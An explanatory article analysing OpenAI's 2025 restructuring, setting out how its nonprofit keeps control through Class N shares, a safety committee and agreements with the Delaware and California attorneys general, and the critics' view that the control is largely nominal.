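# OpenAI's May 2025 claim that its nonprofit keeps control of the company

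## What OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a for-profit business controlled by a charity. Its leaders had spent more than a year trying to end that arrangement, but they gave up the attempt on 5 May. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the business would take a new legal form but that the charity would keep control of it. The text consists of a short statement by Bret Taylor, who chaired the charity's board, and a letter to employees by Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman wrote that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, was at present a nonprofit that "oversees and controls the for-profit", and would remain one.

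Critics soon called this control nominal, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. "Control" covers several powers, and a charity can keep some while losing others: choosing the directors of the business, dismissing them, deciding what it builds and releases, and putting its purpose ahead of its profits.

### The structure since 2019

OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) is a charity founded in 2015. Its legal purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and donors gave them $137 million in cash. OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that by 2019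 the founders thought building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, far more than donations would bring in.

So OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described it as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners invest money and share the returns. Investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit acted as general partner through an entity it wholly owned, so its board could give the company orders even if the nonprofit owned little of the capital.

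Investors also accepted a profit cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and everything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

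The company later became a limited liability company (LLC). OpenAI did not publish its operating agreement, the contract that governs it, but Not for Private Gain, a group of lawyers, former employees and others who opposed the restructuring, quoted the main clause in a letter. Under that clause, the company's duties to the mission and to the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". There is good reason to trust the quotation, because the same statement appears on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract of an affiliate. Rose Chan Loui, an expert in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that OpenAI also advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

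In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as CEO, but it could not keep him out. Staff revolted, he returned within days, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left the board. By May 2025 the board's membership had almost entirely changed, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*.

### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

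People who manage something on behalf of others have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for those others. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the corporation and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose and, through that purpose, to the public. The journalist Garrison Lovely illustrates the difference in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. After Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told Helen Toner, a director who had voted for it, that she had violated her duties. But Toner sat on a charity's board, so she owed her duty to humanity, and a loss to shareholders did not by itself breach it.

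American states rely on their attorneys general to take a charity's directors to court because the public, unlike a company's shareholders, has no organised body of owners who can sue. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers* traces this reasoning to a 1964 California case: usually nobody else is willing to bear the burden of a lawsuit, or in a position to represent the public properly. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's because it works and holds its assets there. Chan Loui explains that a charity that wants to change its purpose also needs a court's approval, and must show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

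Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. (In California, the same term means a charity.) The directors have wide discretion. They owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to help, and an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the law unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. PBC directors weigh the mission against profit, whereas the operating agreement put the mission first.

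### The December 2024 plan and its opponents

OpenAI set out its first restructuring proposal on 27 December 2024. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent advisers, hire staff, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would be very rich but would no longer govern the development of AGI. Chan Loui compares the nonprofit under this proposal to a typical corporate foundation.

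OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise money, because investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had put this demand into contracts. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI might have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it had not restructured by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. One was that OpenAI had not explained who would hold which voting rights.

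Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had already written to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The Markup (2025) reported that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sent an inquiry and asked for an answer by 8 January 2025.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of about 60 California nonprofits and labor groups petitioned Bonta to take legal action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition was mainly worried about the assets. Its spokesman Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that members were "not opposed to any conversion" but wanted a proper accounting and an independent charity at the end of it. In the San Francisco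 Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Blackwell put the charitable assets at over $300 billion. That looks too high, since $300 billion was the valuation of the entire company, including investors' interests.

Two weeks later, the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), addressed to both attorneys general, opposed the sale of the nonprofit's control at any price. More than 30 people signed it, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and a number of former OpenAI employees, one of whom, Page Hedley, led the effort. The letter argued that the nonprofit exists specifically to make AGI go well, that control over a leading AI developer is the best means to that end any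 charity could have, and that no sum of money would buy the same influence back. It compared such a sale to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. As a precedent, it cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company, and the court found that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss.

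The signatories wanted the attorneys general to demand answers about the plan and to stop it. They listed the safeguards that should survive:

- the mission's priority over profit;
- a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce;
- the profit cap;
- a board with a majority of independent directors;
- the nonprofit's ownership of AGI;
- the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safe project that is close to AGI.

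They also asked for a better board, with its own staff and budget and prompt information from management, because the existing safeguards had evidently not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards. They had also found an awkward reply that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave in 2019 when someone asked why the new company was not a PBC. He said OpenAI needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit".

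Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018 and now owned a rival, was suing OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding principles. A federal judge had just dismissed some of Musk's claims and allowed others to go to trial in 2026, according to *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025).

Taylor and Altman both attributed the change of plan to talks with the two attorneys general and to what they had heard from "civic leaders". Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with it. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, responded to that denial with a dry "Sure". Jennings's office later gave an account consistent with OpenAI's, saying in Delaware News (2025) that the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Nobody has published what the officials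 threatened, if they threatened anything.

### What the new plan fixed and what it left open

Compared with the structure it was to replace and with the December 2024 plan, the announcement came to this:

| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | Announcement of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the company | Limited partnership, later LLC | PBC | PBC |
| Who controls it | The nonprofit, as manager | The PBC itself | The nonprofit |
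| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit, by contract | The PBC's public benefit, in balance with profit | "The same mission"; no word on priority |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary stock, no cap |
| The nonprofit's economic interest | Everything above the caps | Shares at a fair valuation | A "large" shareholding of unstated size |

The May and December plans differ substantially in only one row of the table, the one the open letter was about. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many, and that everyone would now have stock in "a normal capital structure". Lovely was unconvinced, arguing that investors would have had little reason to push for the caps' removal if nobody expected profits large enough to reach them.

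Taylor declined to tell reporters how large the nonprofit's stake would be. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap*, a podcast recorded the next day, Chan Loui noted the careful wording and said OpenAI would surely have mentioned a majority stake if it had meant one. The size matters because the nonprofit was about to change from a general partner, which runs the business by virtue of its position, to a shareholder, which has the votes its shares carry. Chan Loui pointed out that a minority holder can still have control if its shares come with special rights, but OpenAI had described none. Oreskovic asked whether the nonprofit would get supervoting shares or whether new investors could dilute its control along with its stake.

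Taylor said on the press call that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that at first they would probably be the same people who sat on its own board. OpenAI did not say whether the nonprofit could also dismiss them, or which board would have the final say on the chief executive. Someone on both boards would owe a duty to the mission as a nonprofit director and a duty to balance the mission with shareholders' interests as a PBC director. OpenAI did not say which duty would prevail when a decision about safety would cost money, which Hedley asked about that day.

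### The headlines and the regulators' reply

Much of the press misreported the announcement. ABS-CBN's *OpenAI abandons plan to become for-profit company* (2025), an AFP story, opened with the statement that the maker of ChatGPT would "continue to be run as a nonprofit". Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company* (2025) accurately described the coming conversion to a PBC despite its headline, and Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) had the same mismatch between headline and text. The business had been for-profit since 2019 and would remain so, in a more conventional form and with no limit on what investors could earn. OpenAI had abandoned its plan to separate that business from the nonprofit, as O'Brien and Beaty, writing for the Associated Press, and others correctly reported.

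The new plan was not final. Microsoft, the largest investor, had not yet agreed to it, and Bonta's office described its review as "an ongoing matter". Jennings told *Wired* that she would examine whether the plan fit OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". Her review lasted until 28 October 2025, when she agreed not to object in return for commitments from the company.

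## OpenAI's case that the nonprofit stays in control

OpenAI's lawyers gave some of the details that the announcement had left out in a letter to Bonta ten days later, on 15 May 2025. Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz wrote it to rebut an April petition from California nonprofits and labor groups, who feared that OpenAI would "eliminate any and all control" by the nonprofit over its core work. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The company would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including a change of mission or a sale.

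On this account, control means the power to choose and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit would no longer manage the business itself, but the directors would have good reason to listen to it because it could remove them at any time. The lawyers cited the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, while OpenAI's nonprofit would share ownership with investors who expect a return.

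### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary stock

OpenAI's argument for restructuring starts from the cost of computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In his letter of 5 May, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars" and might one day require trillions. OpenAI's lawyers said that its richer rivals Google and Meta planned to spend $75 billion and up to $65 billion, respectively, on AI in 2025 alone. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission. By this reasoning, raising money serves the mission, and to raise it, OpenAI has to offer the ordinary stock that investors will buy.

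The lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that others had invested on the condition that it change. The second claim is easier to check. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion when the restructuring went through, as Lovely reported in Obsolete, which shows that investors wanted the change enough to hold back money for it. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had objected that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain" fundraising, but nobody has tested whether OpenAI could have found other investors without the change.

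Altman and Taylor also stressed that the company would have the same mission as the nonprofit, but the lawyers acknowledged that the company's directors would have to balance it against other interests, as in any PBC. OpenAI's assurance in May that this balancing would not compromise the mission therefore depended on the nonprofit's power over the directors.

The last part of the case is about the charity's own money. Altman wanted it to become "the largest and most effective nonprofit in history", with resources that would grow as the company grew. Under the profit caps, it had a claim to enormous sums if the company became very successful in the distant future, but it had little to spend in the meantime. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). When the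 restructuring closed in October, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

OpenAI also had a financial reason to insist on the word "control", because if the nonprofit kept control, nobody had to pay for it. Buyers usually pay extra for shares that let them run a company, and the petitioners wanted the valuation of the charity's assets to reflect that premium. They cited Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and said that even a genuine bid would be irrelevant, because control was not changing hands.

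### Class N shares

The promises became binding terms in October 2025. Bonta's office and the nonprofit signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract dated 27 October. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, with much the same conditions. That morning the company filed its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that binds its directors and shareholders.

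The nonprofit's control rests on a special kind of share, Class N common stock. As long as the nonprofit holds it, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- change the article of the certificate that states its mission, or amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
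- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other shares that carry a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for one class, Class B;
- amend the certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These rights are separate from the nonprofit's ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company in October 2025. The nonprofit has 100% of the power to appoint directors, and Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it could sell all its shares and still control the board. Both belong to a coalition that has been critical of OpenAI, so they had no interest in making the arrangement look good. Many people have confused the nonprofit's shares with its control. An article in Fortune (2026), for instance, stated that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" because it kept only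 a 26% stake.

The nonprofit can also give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board, so the terms protect the nonprofit's control from investors and management much better than from its own directors.

### What it takes to remove a director

OpenAI's May letter and the October agreements both call the nonprofit's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the certificate requires a two-thirds vote of the shareholders for this, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

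Suppose the investors want to remove a director whom the nonprofit supports, and every share has one vote. The nonprofit votes its 26% against removal. The investors need 66.7% of all votes and must get them from the other 74%, so about 90% of the remaining shares must vote for removal (66.7 ÷ 74). Microsoft held roughly 27% when the restructuring closed, so the other investors could not have removed the director without it. Any holder of a little over 7% could have blocked the removal by voting with the nonprofit.

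Even if the investors won a vote to dismiss a director, they could not choose the successor. On a board of nine, they could dismiss three directors one year and three more the next, but the nonprofit would fill each empty seat. The nonprofit can dismiss a director by a decision of its own board, without a shareholder vote.

The 90% figure is only an approximation, because the company's shares differ in their voting rights. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. The single share above 17,870,000,000 is consistent with Bracy's description of a single Class N share. The wording of the California memorandum also implies that Class B shares carry some vote on directors, while other shares have none. The nonprofit's portion of the votes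 on a removal could therefore be larger or smaller than its 26% of the equity.

Dilution would make the nonprofit easier to outvote, because issuing new shares to investors reduces everyone else's percentage. With 20% of the votes, the nonprofit would lose only if 83% of the other votes went against it; with 10%, the figure would be 74%. If it had no ordinary shares left, two-thirds would be enough. The company can issue Class B shares in an acquisition without the nonprofit's approval. A stock market listing would probably bring further dilution, and O'Brien (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that OpenAI had taken a first step towards one. Despite any dilution, the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint directors, provided that the Class N rights survive the listing. Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI in September to confirm that they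 will.

### The stake and the warrant

OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for the company. In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion under the earlier plan. Most of the difference comes from the rise in OpenAI's value, but the nonprofit's percentage also increased. *Not for Private Gain* estimates that the earlier figure represented 9% to 19% of the company.

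The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. If the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the nonprofit gets additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it gets. OpenAI says the stake and warrant together position the nonprofit to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. This claim is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the number of shares involved. The Information, in a report cited by Obsolete, quoted a person involved in the talks as saying that at a valuation of $5 trillion the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars".

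According to its 2025 tax filing, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of that year, plus rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Together these made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. By September 2026, Not for Private Gain estimated the equity alone at close to $200 billion. If that estimate rests on the $852 billion valuation that O'Brien reported in June, the stake has shrunk to about 23% of the company while gaining some $70 billion in value.

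OpenAI was right that the nonprofit's wealth would grow with the business. But the nonprofit's stake adds little to its power over the company beyond votes against a removal.

### Decisions about safety

The October terms are strictest on what they call safety and security. On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or any other interest. If a new model would bring in a billion dollars but testers had found a danger they could not rule out, the directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the danger, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' money.

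A determined director might still find a way to consider profit. OpenAI argues that it needs revenue and investment to pursue its mission, and a director who accepts this could treat a profitable release as serving the mission. The clause rules out profit as an end in itself, but less clearly as a means of pursuing the mission.

The nonprofit also oversees these decisions through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews how the company develops and releases its models. The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee does not have to show that the company has broken a rule.

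This power needs a legal basis, because a committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation. Before October 2025 the nonprofit managed the business and could give it orders. The memorandum therefore requires the two bodies to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The SSC's remit comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution, and Bracy notes that the certificate does not define safety and security decisions. These surely include releasing a model but might not include lobbying against a safety law.

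Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, remained chair of the SSC under the new structure. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may still attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. When the restructuring closed, all the other nonprofit directors sat on both boards. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The agreements require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

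The nonprofit can also use the company's research, models and employees for free, as far as it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this gives the nonprofit access to the expertise it would need to oversee a company far larger than itself.

### What the attorneys general can do

The California memorandum requires the nonprofit to give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Surrendering the Class N shares is not listed, but it would presumably count as a change of control.

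Notice gives the state three weeks to object and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not give the state a veto. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone.

Senior figures from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually. The attorneys general could always have asked a charity for such information, but they now have a schedule for getting it and a signed agreement they can enforce.

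### Which terms the attorneys general required

Because the May announcement and the October terms both come under the heading of nonprofit control, it is easy to credit the first with the contents of the second. OpenAI's public statement and its lawyers' letter covered much less:

| Subject | OpenAI's statements of 5 and 15 May 2025 | October 2025 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Nonprofit's sole power | The same, through Class N shares |
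| Removing directors | Nonprofit can do so at any time | The same, though not as a sole power |
| Nonprofit's consent | Mission changes, sales and other significant decisions | A written list, including new voting shares and changes to Class N rights |
| Weight of the mission | Directors balance it with other interests | Directors consider nothing else on safety and security |
| SSC | No mention | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases |
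| Separate directors | No mention | SSC chair at once, one more within a year |
| State oversight | Talks with both offices continue | 21 days' notice, regular meetings, annual public report |

Jennings claims credit for most of the items in the right-hand column. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments she secured, including the powers to appoint and remove directors, the duty on safety, the SSC's authority, the separate directors, and advance notice of significant governance changes. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta claimed concessions on the use of charitable assets for their intended purpose, the priority of safety, and OpenAI's staying in California.

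Credit for the powers in the top three rows is hard to divide between OpenAI and the two offices, because OpenAI offered those powers in writing in May but was already negotiating with both offices. OpenAI also had its own reason to want them. Not for Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The SSC's authority predates the negotiations over the May plan, and the agreements preserved it.

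OpenAI's case is clearer for the duty to put the mission first on safety. Its lawyers had described a board that would balance three interests, with no exception for safety. Five months later, the certificate included a safety exception. Even Not for Private Gain counted this among the most important improvements on the December 2024 plan.

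## The critics' case that the control is largely nominal

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the organisers of the April open letter wrote to the two attorneys general again. In the new letter, dated 12 May, they called the revised plan "identical in most respects to the original proposal" (Not for Private Gain, 2025). OpenAI had published few details, so they assumed that the nonprofit would have enough votes to elect the company's directors, and otherwise applied Delaware's default rules for a public benefit corporation. One of the five signatories, Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law, had written a book about such corporations.

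The letter is thus a judgment on an ordinary PBC, and the group accepted that OpenAI could do better by writing unusual terms into the company's certificate. In October it did so, at the attorneys general's insistence, and in November Not for Private Gain compared the result with what had gone before. The table combines the two assessments, using the six safeguards from the April letter:

| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | May 2025 plan under default rules | October 2025 terms |
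|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Leaders' duty to the mission, enforceable by the attorneys general | Yes | No | Only through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the October agreements |
| Profit caps | Yes | No | No |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safe project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but not in the certificate |

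The May letter focused on the top two rows. The group wanted the company to have a legal duty to put the mission first and someone able to enforce it. It gave three reasons why the plan would provide neither.

### What the company's directors owe

PBC directors must balance profit against the mission no matter who appoints them, and a shareholder that controls the votes cannot tell them to follow the shareholder's own duty instead. If the nonprofit dismisses the company's directors for putting profit first, their replacements will face the same circumstances with the same duty, and may feel bound to make the same choice even if they expect to be dismissed for it too.

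This argument proves less than the group wanted. PBC directors have wide discretion, which protects those who favour the mission as well as those who favour profit. The law will seldom require a single answer, so new directors could well decide differently. But the nonprofit would have to rely on their convictions, because it would have little hope of forcing a reluctant board in court. The group wrote that in the decade or so since Delaware passed its statute, there had been no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit.

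The group asked for a certificate that made the mission and the Charter the directors' primary duty. The October terms do this only for safety and security, and the group regretted that they go no further. It gave lobbying as an example of a decision in which commercial interests might come first. The exception for safety and security could be broad. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who signed both letters, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, recorded on 4 November 2025, that there is "at least an argument" that the SSC decides for itself what counts as a safety and security issue.

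It is also uncertain whether the exception would survive an investor challenge. In an earlier podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, Whitmer explained that a certificate cannot contradict the statute, which defines a PBC as a company that balances competing interests. He thought OpenAI might be able to put "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, but warned that shareholders could contest whatever it wrote. The October clause goes further by ruling out any balancing on safety. If the clause holds, it should help shareholders who care about the mission. Whitmer thinks a lawsuit over neglected safety now has a better chance of succeeding, and the nonprofit owns far more than the 2% of shares needed to bring one.

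### Electing directors and running the business

Whitmer described the nonprofit under the old structure as having its "hand on the lever". As a shareholder in an ordinary PBC, it would only choose who held that control. The group's letter quoted a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court opinion that described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". Under corporate law, shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but the directors and executives run the business. The group also cited press reports that OpenAI had not settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors, though OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta three days later that it could.

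In Whitmer's example, the company is about to release a model that appears unsafe but would make money. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could simply order the company not to release it.

In a standard PBC, the company's directors would decide whether to release the model, and they could weigh the danger against the revenue. The nonprofit could try to persuade them. If that failed, it could replace them, provided it had the power and enough time before the release. Afterwards it could sue as a shareholder, but such cases can take years, and a ruling might come long after the model had done harm.

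Under the October terms, the SSC can halt the release without persuading or replacing anyone at the company, and the company's directors must disregard the revenue. In this example, the terms restore most of what the nonprofit would have lost in a standard PBC. Not for Private Gain called the SSC's approval rights the most important change from OpenAI's original proposal.

If the company wanted to sell a safe model only to the highest bidders, the nonprofit might object because the mission is to benefit all of humanity. As manager, it could have ordered wider access. Now it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them, unless it could present the matter as a safety issue.

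The nonprofit has also lost its direct power to fire the chief executive, which its board used against Altman in 2023. That power now belongs to the company's board. In May, Not for Private Gain had asked that the nonprofit be able to fire executives as well as directors. The blogger Mowshowitz, in an otherwise furious post titled *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, found the terms on control better than he had expected but regretted the lack of this power.

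### The reach of the attorneys general

While the nonprofit managed the company, the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors responsible for whatever the company did. They have no comparable authority over a PBC, so when the nonprofit gives up a power, they can no longer oversee how that power is used. The group argued that, unless a crime was committed, only shareholders could then act against the company's board. Whitmer expected that most shareholders with enough shares to sue would want more profit.

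To remedy this, the group proposed that the nonprofit keep at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, or that the certificate name another enforcer. Whitmer pictured an outside body with no ties to OpenAI, a reason to defend the public interest, and enough money to take on one of the world's largest corporations. He admitted it was hard to imagine such a body being as powerful as a state.

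The October agreements address this objection better than they address the other two. They contain 20 requirements, by the group's count, and the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks them. The two offices can also act against the nonprofit's directors for misusing their remaining powers, for instance if they keep company directors who undermine the mission or if the SSC allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The group concluded that the attorneys general have narrower authority than before but may exercise more oversight in practice. Whitmer said it had been unclear a year earlier whether either office was looking at OpenAI as a charity.

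### AGI and the warrant

The old structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Since October 2025 the company has been free to sell AGI like any other product. A new agreement, announced the same day as the restructuring, extended Microsoft's rights to 2032, expanded them to include AGI, and let Microsoft commercialise it independently.

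Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of a stock market listing. Whitmer could not see how the nonprofit would ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it does not control. This lack of control also limits the SSC, which oversees only the company and the affiliates that the company controls, not Microsoft. If the SSC halted an OpenAI release for safety reasons, it might be unable to stop Microsoft from using the same technology, unless the contract between the two companies provides for that.

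People's views of this loss tend to depend on how they expect AGI to arrive. If AGI arrives abruptly and transforms the economy, whoever governs it will have extraordinary power. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, pointed out that if it instead spreads gradually through ordinary products, there may never be an obvious moment for a charity to take over. Whitmer thinks an abrupt arrival is likely enough that the loss "stings".

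The group objects that the warrant's 15-year term may reward speed. The profit caps also gave the nonprofit more money the better the company did, but as far as outsiders know, they set no deadline. If the SSC's caution delayed the required tenfold rise in the share price until the sixteenth year, the nonprofit could lose a great deal of money. The safety clause may be weakest here because it is especially easy to argue that a charity's money serves the mission.

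### The Midas Project and the profits above the cap

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, shares these worries but places more emphasis on the money. In June 2025 it and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documents and testimony about OpenAI's governance and leadership. *The OpenAI Files* says the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense", but warns that its board might lack the authority to hold the company to the mission. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's executive director, said in The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that each reader might lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled".

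When the restructuring closed in October, The Midas Project issued a statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The group recalled Brockman's promise that, if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would be returned to the world. It argued that the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows under the profit caps. In its view, the nonprofit's acceptance of a 26% stake and a warrant of unknown value meant that humanity was "voluntarily surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

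Whether the nonprofit made a bad trade depends on how much the company earns. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors receive everything up to that limit before the nonprofit receives anything. If the company pays out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $52 billion with a 26% stake. If it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $728 billion under the caps and $260 billion with the stake. The nonprofit gets the same amount under either arrangement if the company pays out about $370 billion (272 ÷ 0.74).

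Mowshowitz thinks Levine's figure was too low, and OpenAI has raised more capital since. Doubling the figure would move the break-even point to about $735 billion. The warrant would narrow the gap at the high end, but outsiders can't calculate by how much. So The Midas Project is probably wrong if OpenAI is moderately successful, and probably right if it becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the outcome that investors who pay hundreds of billions for the company are betting on.

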